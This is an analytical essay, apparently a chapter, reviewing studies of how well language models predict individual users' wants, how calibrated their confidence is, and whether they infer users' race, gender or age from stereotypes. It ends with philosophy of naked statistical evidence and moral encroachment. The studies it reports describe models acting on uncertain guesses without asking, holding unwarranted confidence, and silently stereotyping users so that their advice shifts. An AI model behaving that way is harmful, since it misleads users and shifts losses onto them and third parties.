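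Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer Anthropic model. With the interview and the person's other survey answers, the model picked the exact answer 72.8% of the time. With demographics, it did so 60.4% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the model's relative accuracy with the richest information was about 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5). But giving everybody the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, which is a relative accuracy of 75%. The 92% is therefore not the share of a person that the model has captured, because most of it can be reached without knowing anything about that person.

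Even so, a gain of over 12 points from knowing the individual is substantial. For questions with ordered answers, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64, against 0.76 between people's own answers two weeks apart. These figures estimate the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, so they tend to be higher than plain correlations. The most likely reason for the contrast with Peng and colleagues is that a record helps a lot when it is relevant to the question. The interviews covered people's lives and their views of society, and the survey asked about related subjects, though the researchers removed questions that overlapped directly.

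*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel of 2,058 Americans that Peng and colleagues later used. Its twins, built on GPT-4.1-mini, were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency of 81.7%. These figures are compatible with the disappointing ones above, because the study did not test twins that had only demographic facts and so could not show how much of the 72% came from knowing the individual. The newer models that Zhang and Ma tested scored similarly on these tasks, between 67.8% and 72.0%.

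Policy choices look more like wants than personality scores do. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors used data from an experiment in which Brazilians chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. They fine-tuned (further trained) six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B, on some of these choices. The models then predicted the remaining choices better than the rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. This is evidence that models can detect preferences that cut across party lines, but the rule is a weak baseline, because a model could beat it by learning which policies are popular with everyone.

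The most encouraging correlations from ordinary survey data come from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built twins of 500 people from a German household survey, using up to 728 answers from each. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), reached a correlation across people of 0.59, enough to put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. The extra information helped most on questions where the most common answer was often wrong, which is where an assistant would need it. But the questions were largely about facts of people's lives, such as work, housing and migration, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's rent and working hours predict their income much better than they predict whether the person would mind waiting three weeks for a doctor.

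A Dutch study tested models in conditions closer to those of an assistant with a long memory. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, gave models people's answers from before 2023 and asked them to predict what the same people said later. In the richest version, software retrieved each person's most relevant old answers for each new question, much as an assistant searches its memory. GPT-5.4 then predicted the exact answer 53.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% when it had background facts and 47.8% when it had no information about the person. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse. All of them did worst on subjective questions and on people with rare patterns of answers.

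Scores in the next table are comparable only within a row, because some studies gave partial credit for near misses and others did not. The last column shows how many percentage points the person's own record added to the score from demographic or background facts alone.

| Study and model | No personal information | Demographic or background facts | Full record | Gain from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
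| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 0.2 |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% | 2.4 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen3-30B | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 |
| Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 12.4 |

These gains can go into the earlier formula for the value of help, again with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 5. Suppose that an assistant has its user's full record but only demographic facts about a stranger, and that wants are as predictable as survey answers. At the rates that Park and colleagues measured, helping the user is worth 5.92 and helping the stranger 4.06, so helping the user is worth more until the stranger's stakes reach about 1.46 times hers. At the rates of Jia and colleagues, that threshold is 1.14 times. The epistemic defence therefore has some support, but how much depends heavily on whether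 the assistant's record of the user is relevant to the want in question.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used the same American panel to test whether models could predict if a person would buy a given product, such as a box of juice pouches at $9.43. With the whole survey record, GPT-5.4-nano was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 85% for people's agreement with their own earlier answers. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did not reliably improve on this. The small model's accuracy rose to between 62% and 63% when it was given only the answers to seven relevant survey questions, four about restraint in spending and three about liking distinctive brands, along with rules for using them. A search procedure had picked the questions and written the rules. Part of the error therefore comes from how models use a record,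 which developers can improve. But asking the person takes a few seconds and is still far more accurate than either method.

### When a model says 90% and is right 70% of the time

Poor guesses do less harm when an assistant assigns them low confidence. If it assigns 90% confidence to the guess that each of 100 users minds waiting for an appointment, good calibration means that about 90 of them do. If only 70 do, the assistant is wrong about 30 users rather than about 10.

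In the clinic example, overconfidence turns an apparent gain into a loss. The opening is worth 8 units to the man, so the assistant should book it for the woman only if its confidence is above 75%. At 90% confidence, the opening seems to be worth 9.2 units to her, a gain of 1.2. If the assistant is right only 70% of the time, the opening is worth 7.6 units to her, and each booking loses 0.4 units on average. Over 100 such bookings, the apparent gain is 120 units, but the result is 40 units of harm, nearly all of it invisible to the assistant's users.

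An assistant that was equally accurate but stated 70% would leave all 100 openings alone. This would avoid the harm, but it would also miss every case in which the user did need the opening more. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a model that always gives its average success rate as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. Suppose instead that the assistant was 90% sure about 50 of the users and 50% sure about the other 50, and was right at those rates. It would take the 50 openings in the first group, do 60 units of good and leave the other 50 alone. All three assistants are right about 70 users out of 100 and differ only in the confidence they state.

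Recent measurements suggest that real models resemble the overconfident assistant more than the other two. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Most of the questions concerned facts, logic or reading comprehension. The purchase study shows that an individual's choices are hard to predict, so if the same pattern holds, models would be considerably overconfident about them too, but these tests do not establish that.

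One test, LifeEval, resembles an inference about a person. It gives a model only someone's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official US life tables. Models that reason in text before answering did very well, with an average confidence of 53.5% when the true probability was 54.2%. Ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% when the true probability was 52.8%. Across all the models, when a guess had to fall within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

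Reasoning models can be very well calibrated about someone they know only as a member of a group, which is encouraging, but they may well have learned published life tables in training. No comparable table shows how many people who write slightly worried messages about a rash would hate to wait three weeks.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models factual questions with answers and asked how confident they were that each answer was correct. The same answer, worded identically, appeared sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. If the same bias affected preferences, a model might give more weight to its own guess that a user hates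 waiting than to her statement that she does, although her statement deserves more. The experiment covered only factual questions, so this is speculation.

Models also tend to be overconfident when they carry out tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), all three methods of asking an agent for its confidence gave figures above its actual success rate. The figures were still useful for ranking, because the agent succeeded more often when its confidence was higher. Developers who have records of how often an assistant was right can therefore correct its stated confidence before it acts. For example, they can lower a stated 90% to 70% if the assistant was right 70% of the time when it stated 90%.

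### Confidence about preferences

Far fewer studies test whether models' confidence about what a particular person wants is justified. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures models' confidence in their recommendations, but it counts a recommendation as correct if the item exists in the catalogue, whether or not the user would have liked it. Average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, and depended more on the model than on the catalogue. This shows that stated confidence can be nearly constant while accuracy changes a lot, but not how well confidence matches users' tastes.

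*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a preference model that represents each user's tastes as a range of possibilities instead of a single estimate. When a user has revealed little, the range is wide and the model makes less extreme predictions. It was better calibrated than a standard alternative in most settings tested. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence about users, at least in specialised systems that learn from comparisons between answers.

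The most relevant evidence about ordinary assistants comes from Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*. They used language models to help write simulated conversations in which a user's preference was clearly stated, uncertain, or superseded by something the user said later. For example, one user says that she prefers savoury food and later mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries. An assistant can act on the old preference, ask for information, check whether the preference still holds, offer options without committing itself, or change course.

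When a preference was clear, human judges chose the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and mostly chose replies that asked, checked or offered options. Dey and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Given four candidate replies to an uncertain preference, the models picked a suitable one 82.4% of the time, where chance was 50%. When they wrote their own replies, only 36.9% were suitable, and 59% mainly acted on the uncertain preference. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62% suitable, but picking one of the five responses at random would have reached 60%.

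The models had trouble choosing what to do. When the researchers told them which response to use, they carried it out 95% of the time. Reminders and instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem, though targeted training helped somewhat. Models can therefore often tell that a preference is doubtful when they are shown the options, but they still act on it when they are not shown them.

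The 59% figure may not apply directly to the clinic. The researchers classified each reply by its dominant strategy, and many of the replies that mainly acted on a preference also contained a question or a hedge. The users were simulated. The conversations were about tailoring, where acting on a weak guess may do little harm, and a model might be more careful when someone else's appointment is at stake. Still, the human judges disliked the habit of acting on guesses even when little was at stake, and an assistant with that habit will have to overcome it before it can favour anyone cautiously.

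### From survey answers to live wants

Most of the accuracy figures above come from questionnaires, but an assistant at work is in some ways better placed to infer what a user wants. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked twins about new topics, whereas a user who wants a dermatologist has just written a message about her rash. One sentence about the rash may reveal more about how urgent her need is than hundreds of answers about her personality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) offers weak support for this. It tested whether text from users helped models predict their personality scores. Most models stayed close to generic expectations, but GPT-4 did better on certain traits. However, personality scores are very different from what a user wants at the moment, and the study did not directly measure how well models infer the latter.

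Questionnaires may also make people look more predictable than they are, because respondents choose from a few listed answers and their choice has no consequences. Park and colleagues included five games in which participants could win real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. The interviews and surveys that had greatly improved predictions of opinions did not improve predictions in these games. The average error was 0.29 with the full record and 0.27 with demographics, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. If models predict what people say much better than what they do when money is at stake, the favourable survey results are a poor guide to bookings and purchases.

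Survey scales are also a limited basis for favouring one person over another. They can show that one person rates waiting as worse than another does, but two people who both answer 6 out of 7 may stand to lose very different amounts. One may have an itchy arm and the other a mole that has changed shape. Even perfect predictions of both answers would not show whose appointment should come first.

A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. An assistant could record its guess about what a user wants, and its confidence in that guess, just before asking her. Developers could then count how often it was right at each level of confidence and lower the confidence levels that were too high. Accepted bookings would not show whether the guess was right, because a user who would happily have waited three weeks will usually accept Thursday too.

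## Do the inferences rest on the person or on stereotypes about their group?

Digital twins built from 14 demographic facts did almost as well as twins built from 500 of a person's own answers. So a model's predictions of what a user wants may reflect only what people of her age, sex and education tend to want. That would undermine the epistemic defence of favouring her, which depends on knowledge that distinguishes her from whoever would lose out.

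Most people don't state their age or race when they ask for a dermatologist, so an assistant usually has to guess them before it can apply a stereotype. Several teams have tested whether models make such guesses, what triggers them, and whether the guesses change the help users get.

### Reading a model's picture of its user

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open-weight models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The simulated users came from 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Each user greeted the model, then asked for advice six times, each time mentioning a food, drink, hobby or character trait. For example, a user might say they often eat miso soup and ask what else to try. Some of these items were stereotypes of a particular group, and others, such as bread and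 water, were neutral. Only some users stated their group in the greeting.

The team used *probes* to find out what the models had inferred. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a particular fact from them. To build the probe for race, the team gave the models greetings in which users either stated their race or did not, followed by the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is". The probe learned to predict the stated race, or "no information" if there was none, from the activations at that point. The team then inserted the same unfinished sentence at several stages of the simulated conversations and recorded the probe's predictions.

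When users mentioned stereotypically Asian items without stating their race, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when users asked the models directly about their race, gender, age or status, no more than 2% of answers named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked to write a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. Users therefore cannot rely on asking an assistant what it has inferred about them.

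A model may not use all the information that a probe can find in it, so the indirect requests are better evidence that the inferences affect users. The effect in those requests was significant only for some groups and models.

### When users have already said who they are

In other conversations, a user stated one identity and then mentioned things associated with another. For example, a user might say he is a man and then ask about clothing design. Stating an identity usually weakened the effect of stereotypes but did not always remove it. The probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of Llama's conversations. Gemma was more susceptible. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe picked the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned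 the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

This is a problem for the idea that an assistant may favour its user cautiously and stop when she corrects it. If a few hobbies can outweigh "I am a man", a worried sentence might outweigh "I don't mind waiting". The comparison isn't exact, because a user who says she doesn't mind waiting has told the assistant what to do, so it doesn't need to infer what sort of person she is. Even so, a model that acknowledges a correction may not follow it for the rest of the conversation.

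The researchers also used the probes to correct the models. A probe has a set of weights for each group, which indicate how the activations differ when a user belongs to that group. The researchers multiplied the weights for the user's stated group by a constant and added the result to the model's activations as it wrote its answers, a technique known as *steering*. By the end of the conversation, the steered models rated the stated group as the most likely ending to the unfinished sentence in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. Too large a constant ruined the answers, which eventually contained only the group's name.

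Steering worked much less well for users who had not stated an identity. When the researchers steered the models towards "no information", answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The technique could restore an identity that the user had stated, but it could not stop a model from inferring one from stereotypes. An assistant needs to avoid such inferences more often than it needs to restore a stated identity, because most of its users will never tell it which group they belong to.

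### Weaker effects in real conversations

Few people make six stereotyped remarks in a row. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used more than 34,000 real conversations between models and people who had reported their own demographics. They asked Kimi K2.6, a far larger open-weight model, to infer seven attributes from about 7,500 of these conversations. Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency.

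Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several ways of signalling race across 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They also asked each model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue suggested a Black user. The ranges for first names come from three lists of names.

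| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored note stating the user's race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | close to 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

When users gave no cue about their race, Llama and OLMo answered "White" for nearly all of them, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". A default of "White" is an inference from group frequencies, and it is wrong about every Black user who hasn't mentioned race. GPT-5.2's default is better, but when it did guess, its guesses were still associated with different advice. For the same job, it recommended starting salaries about $1,239 higher for users it had inferred were Black than for users it had inferred were White.

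*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 18 models, seems to contradict these findings. It gave the models 212 questions that contained no demographic information, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told them to infer who had asked. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models mostly guessed that the person was male, White, well-off, urban and educated. When they guessed that a woman had asked, they tended to cite caring, empathy or planning. For example, a model guessed that a woman had asked the cruise question because women supposedly plan holidays in advance.

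The studies disagree mostly because the researchers gave the models different evidence and different tasks. The simulated users supplied far more stereotyped evidence than real users do, and the audit explicitly invited guesses, which an ordinary conversation does not. Differences between models also matter, and the studies agree on this point. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both usually withheld judgement when they had no evidence. Panda and colleagues found that a model's reluctance to guess had more to do with how its developers had trained it than with its size.

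Not all newer models have become more cautious. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and with many qualifications, while the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Random guessing would have scored 33%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23% and 35%, but their average confidence ranged from 73% to 88%. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, even Claude Fable 5 got the 17-year-old's age roughly right only 26% of the time.

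The three texts show that models can misjudge a user who writes unlike other people of the same age. They were chosen because they defy a stereotype, so they cannot show how often models misjudge people in general. The models' confidence gave little warning of these mistakes, and neither did their explanations. After learning the right answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, although it had been the least accurate and the most confident. Developers therefore shouldn't treat a model's ability to describe its own stereotyping as evidence that it has stopped stereotyping.

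Voice assistants have more evidence of a user's group, because a voice often suggests the speaker's age and gender. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept speech. Qwen3-Omni recognised elderly speakers 88.1% of the time. When it had only the voice, it chose a stereotyped continuation over a counter-stereotyped one 53.1% of the time. When the researchers also stated in text that the speaker was elderly, this rose to 85.3%. Across the models, such labels improved the answers when users had asked for help suited to their age or gender, but increased stereotyping when they had not. Much of the stereotyping remained when a transcript replaced the speech, which suggests that it came from the underlying language model.

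When a user states her identity, a model may therefore fail to retain the statement, as Gemma did, or retain it and apply the associated stereotype. A user who wants to avoid both problems would do better to state her preferences than her identity.

### Stereotyped help without a guess about identity

A cue can also change a model's advice when the model has not placed the user in any group. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo never identified users of African American dialect as Black, yet its advice to them differed from its advice to users of standard English by 4% to 8%, a larger gap than in either of the other models. It seems to have responded to the wording itself, since the reading difficulty of a prompt predicted the advice in every combination of model and task the team examined.

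In the real conversations, the topic generally predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, medical care, benefits, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the furthest groups averaged $342, while individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. Llama recommended higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of looking for a job. Younger people talk about job-hunting more often, so they got slightly worse advice on average, even if the model inferred nothing about their age.

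Some of these influences are hard to defend as evidence of anything. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor than users who had asked for creative writing, although their medical questions were identical. An assistant influenced in this way might try harder to get the dermatology opening for a user who had talked about her dog. That would be worse for the epistemic defence than relying on an accurate stereotype, which gives at least some information about how much a person minds waiting.

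Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of such effects inside five models. They wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except that one was neutral and the other contained cues to the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They subtracted the model's activations in the neutral conversation from those in the cued one, and found that larger differences tended to accompany larger changes in the films, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, but cues suggesting a White user changed them in none, perhaps because the default films were already similar to those a model would recommend to a White user.

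The researchers next removed the part of the activations that corresponded to a cue. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender part cut the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-stereotyped ones almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, race and age were harder to separate, and race-stereotyped and age-stereotyped films both became rarer. Telling a model to ignore demographics had much less effect, and occasionally made stereotyped films more common. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found a response to the cues' subject matter rather than a representation of the user's identity.

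Their result need not conflict with the audit of bare questions, in which a simple instruction to abstain eliminated most guesses about race and gender. The audit's instruction only had to stop the models from writing down a guess, whereas an instruction to ignore demographics has to stop a cue from influencing an answer about something else, such as films. Neplenbroek and colleagues likewise found that telling models to disregard a user's characteristics helped only with political questions. So an assistant that declines to guess its user's race may still give different help in response to cues about race.

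Evidence about a person is especially hard to separate from a stereotype when it consists of the user's own opinions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts typical Republican or Democratic views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican account's answers used words such as "economy" and "local" more often, while the Democratic account's answers used words such as "democracy" and "global" more often. The results were similar whether the views were in ChatGPT's memory or in the user's standing instructions. The test used only three accounts, and ChatGPT's answers vary somewhat at random.

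The user in this test did oppose gun control. But inferring from this that the user cares most about the economy depends on what other people with that opinion are like, and the inference will be wrong about a gun owner whose main worry is the climate. Almost any inference about an unstated want relies on other people in this way, so it matters how closely the people the model generalises from resemble the user in the relevant respect, and whether she can overrule the result by saying what she wants. For someone with a worried question about a rash, people who have asked the same worried question are a better comparison group than women of her age.

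Nobody knows much about how such inferences affect users over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used personalised models, but it instructed the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further.

### What can be wrong with an accurate generalisation

Suppose that a generalisation about a group is true and that the assistant applies it with the right degree of confidence. Philosophers often discuss what could still be wrong by considering something that happened to the historian John Hope Franklin. He was hosting a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995 when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black. In the usual telling, so were most of the staff and very few of the members, so her assumption had statistics on its side. (It also ignored better evidence, as Franklin recalled that all the attendants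 wore uniforms.)

Philosophie.ch (2022) distinguishes four views of her mistake. The first is that she was right to believe that Franklin was staff and wrong only to act on it. The second is that her belief was rational given the evidence but morally wrong to hold. The third is that statistics are never enough to justify a belief about an individual, a claim that the next section examines. The fourth is that the moral stakes made her belief irrational, though the same evidence would have been enough had less been at stake.

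Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, separates the accuracy of a statistic from its *projectability*, which is whether it can be extended to new cases. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some idea, usually unstated, of the conditions under which it would continue to hold. That idea can be mistaken even when the statistic is correct, and this flaw is not specifically moral. A shopkeeper who has traded only through a wet April may be right that half his customers bought umbrellas but wrong to order the same number for July.

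Suppose that older patients at the clinic have accepted later appointments more often than younger ones. They may mind waiting less, or receptionists may have offered them the later dates first. If an assistant infers from this pattern that its 70-year-old user is happy to wait, it applies the statistic to online booking, where no receptionist influences the choice. Inferences from demographic statistics are especially prone to this error because the statistics often reflect how other people have treated a group, and it is easy to mistake them for facts about what its members are like. A language model has trouble distinguishing the two because the text it learned from often describes a pattern without its cause.

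This criticism applies equally to flattering generalisations. If a statistic does not hold for the user, the assistant lacks the knowledge it seems to have about her, and the third party gives something up for no good reason.

Rima Basu, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger and Sarah Moss have defended versions of *moral encroachment*, the claim that moral stakes affect what it is rational to believe. It resembles an older claim about practical stakes. A waiter's vague memory that a sauce contains no nuts may be good enough for most diners, but not for one with a severe allergy. On the moral version, the risk of wronging someone raises the amount of evidence needed to believe something about them.

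The versions differ about what the risk affects. Basu holds that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. Moss extends the idea to credences, so that a moral risk can count against being 80% sure of something as well as against believing it outright. Bolinger focuses on *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as settled when deciding what to do. She argues that some generalisations repeatedly expose the same people to the same mistake, and that these small risks add up to a serious wrong.

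Acceptance is the easiest of these ideas to apply to an assistant because it doesn't require the assistant to have beliefs. An assistant that books the opening without asking has treated it as settled that the woman would hate to wait. The point about repetition also applies more strongly to a widely used model than to one woman at a club, because the model could make the same mistake about every user who resembles the first.

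Critics of moral encroachment reply that evidence alone settles what to believe. If 80% of similar users mind waiting, and the assistant knows nothing else relevant, it should be 80% confident that this user does too, regardless of who might be hurt. The stakes are a reason to act differently, perhaps by asking first. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, argue from general principles about belief and justification that moral and evidential demands cannot be in complete harmony. The hope for such harmony is one of the main motives for moral encroachment. Someone can reject moral encroachment without approving of profiling. Ross, in *Profiling, Neutrality and Social Equality*, accepts that evidence alone determines which beliefs are justified, but holds that people can have moral reasons to suspend judgement, including a concern for social equality.

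The critics have the better case when it comes to an assistant's credences. The 75% threshold for booking already accounts for the man's interests, because it depends on how much the opening is worth to him. If the evidence supported 80% and the assistant lowered its credence to 70% because he might lose out, it would count his interests twice and fail to book the opening when booking would do more good. It would also be poorly calibrated, because 80% of the users to whom it assigned 70% would mind waiting. Bolinger's version avoids this difficulty by letting the assistant remain 80% confident and still decline to treat the matter as settled.

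### When the stereotype helps the user

A stereotype that gets someone an early appointment doesn't seem to wrong her in the way the woman at the club wronged Franklin. Some group-based adaptations are plainly welcome. Yan and colleagues point out that recommending suitable films to a user who seems to be a child may protect the child, and that removing the influence of age would remove this benefit.

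Favourable generalisations pose a problem for moral encroachment. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes racial generalisations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier, not harder, to justify. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to believe a patient who reports severe pain, when doubting an honest patient would be a grave wrong. If the stakes can lower the standard of evidence as well as raise it, a theory meant to rule out racial generalisations could support some of them.

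Ross considers positive profiling dubious because, like negative profiling, it threatens social equality. This seems right where people compete for something. For example, anyone who gives young professionals priority on the presumption that they are pressed for time also presumes that everyone else can wait.

A small difference between groups can have a large effect on how the assistant treats their members. In the clinic example, the opening is worth 8 units to the patient on the waiting list and either 10 or 2 to the user, depending on whether she minds waiting. Suppose the assistant judges this by age alone, using accurate figures that 80% of younger users and 70% of older users mind waiting. With a threshold of 75%, this ten-point difference leads the assistant to book the opening for every younger user and no older one.

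Among 100 younger users, 80 gain 2 units more than the other patients would have gained, and 20 gain 6 units less, for a net benefit of 40. Among 100 older users, 70 would also have benefited more from the opening than the person waiting for it, but none of them gets it. If the assistant had asked all 200 users and they had answered honestly, the net benefit would have been 300.

Nearly all the harm from the stereotype therefore falls on people other than the user it favours. Patients on the waiting list lose openings to users who didn't need them, and older users miss out because of what is true of other older people.

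An assistant could still use what it knows about groups to decide when to ask. Even a weak sign that a user is worried is a good enough reason to ask how soon she wants to be seen. But if the assistant asked only younger users, older users would lose out again, this time because they weren't asked.

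## Can an inference from statistics amount to knowledge of what a person wants?

One explanation of the mistake at the Cosmos Club was that statistics never justify a belief about an individual. People don't follow that rule in practice, since they rely on frequencies when they check a weather forecast or buy insurance. But a puzzle about lotteries makes the rule harder to dismiss.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two ways of concluding that a lottery ticket has lost. In the first, someone holds one of a million tickets and reasons from the odds, without having heard who won. In the second, she holds a ticket with odds of one in a thousand and reads in the newspaper that other numbers won. Newspapers make mistakes, so she still can't be certain, and Enoch and colleagues choose the figures so that her chance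 of having won is one in a million in both cases. Most people would say that she knows she has lost only in the second case. Adding more tickets to the first lottery would not change their minds, so knowledge seems to require something more than a high probability.

Courts face the same puzzle. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines a driver who is injured swerving to avoid a weaving cab. She could not see the cab's colour, but 60% of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. A civil claim need only be more probable than not, so 60% is enough, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay. In Thomson's criminal version, Tice fires 95 pellets at an enemy while someone else independently fires five. A single pellet kills the victim, and it is 95% likely to be one of Tice's. Thomson cites a survey in which over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable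 doubt" at 95% or lower, but convicting Tice of murder on this evidence still seems wrong.

Thomson adapted the cab story from a real lawsuit over a bus in Massachusetts in 1941. Only one company ran a line on the street in question, but the courts refused to hold it liable on that basis. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, points out that this is odd given how courts usually treat witnesses. A court would normally accept an unchallenged eyewitness who identified the company's bus, even though such a witness may well be right less than 90% of the time, but it would not accept evidence that the company ran 90% of the buses. Such evidence is called *naked statistical evidence* because it consists only of frequencies in a group to which the individual belongs. Ross notes that psychologists have found a reluctance to rely on it among people other than lawyers and philosophers.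 Sharadin's *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018) raised the same problem for software that predicts what incapacitated patients would want.

### One window seat, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book a flight with one window seat left, and the assistant is 90% confident that she wants it. It might be confident because 90% of similar users want a window seat, because she chose one on nine of her last ten flights, or because she said last month that she likes them. The assistant is equally confident in each case, so if only some of these grounds give it knowledge of what she wants, the difference must lie in how the evidence relates to her.

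On the classical account of knowledge, as Thomson sets it out, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her reason for believing it is good enough. Whether a language model has beliefs is a hard question, but for an assistant, acceptance in Bolinger's sense can take the place of belief. The assistant accepts that the woman wants the window if it books the seat without asking her. Courts offer a precedent for this substitution, since Enoch and colleagues apply their standard to a court's findings, and a finding is an institutional act that needn't match any one person's belief. The remaining question, on which philosophers disagree, is what makes a reason good enough.

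### A causal link to the user

Thomson suspected that people object to naked statistics because such evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact at issue. She called evidence that has one *individualised*. Testimony that the cab looked red would qualify, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. So would news that a party Red Cab threw for its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl, because the party would explain the accident. Evidence that a red cab with an apparently drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on shortly afterwards would also qualify, because the same man's drunkenness would explain both accidents. Thomson did not think that individualised evidence had to make the conclusion more probable, and she accepted that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics.

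The woman's statement is individualised in the same way as the second crash. A lasting fondness for window seats would explain both why she said last month that she likes them and why she would want this one. Her record is also individualised if she chose the seats herself. If her employer's travel desk assigned them, or if window seats were the last ones available, her tastes do not explain the record, so it is poor evidence of what she likes.

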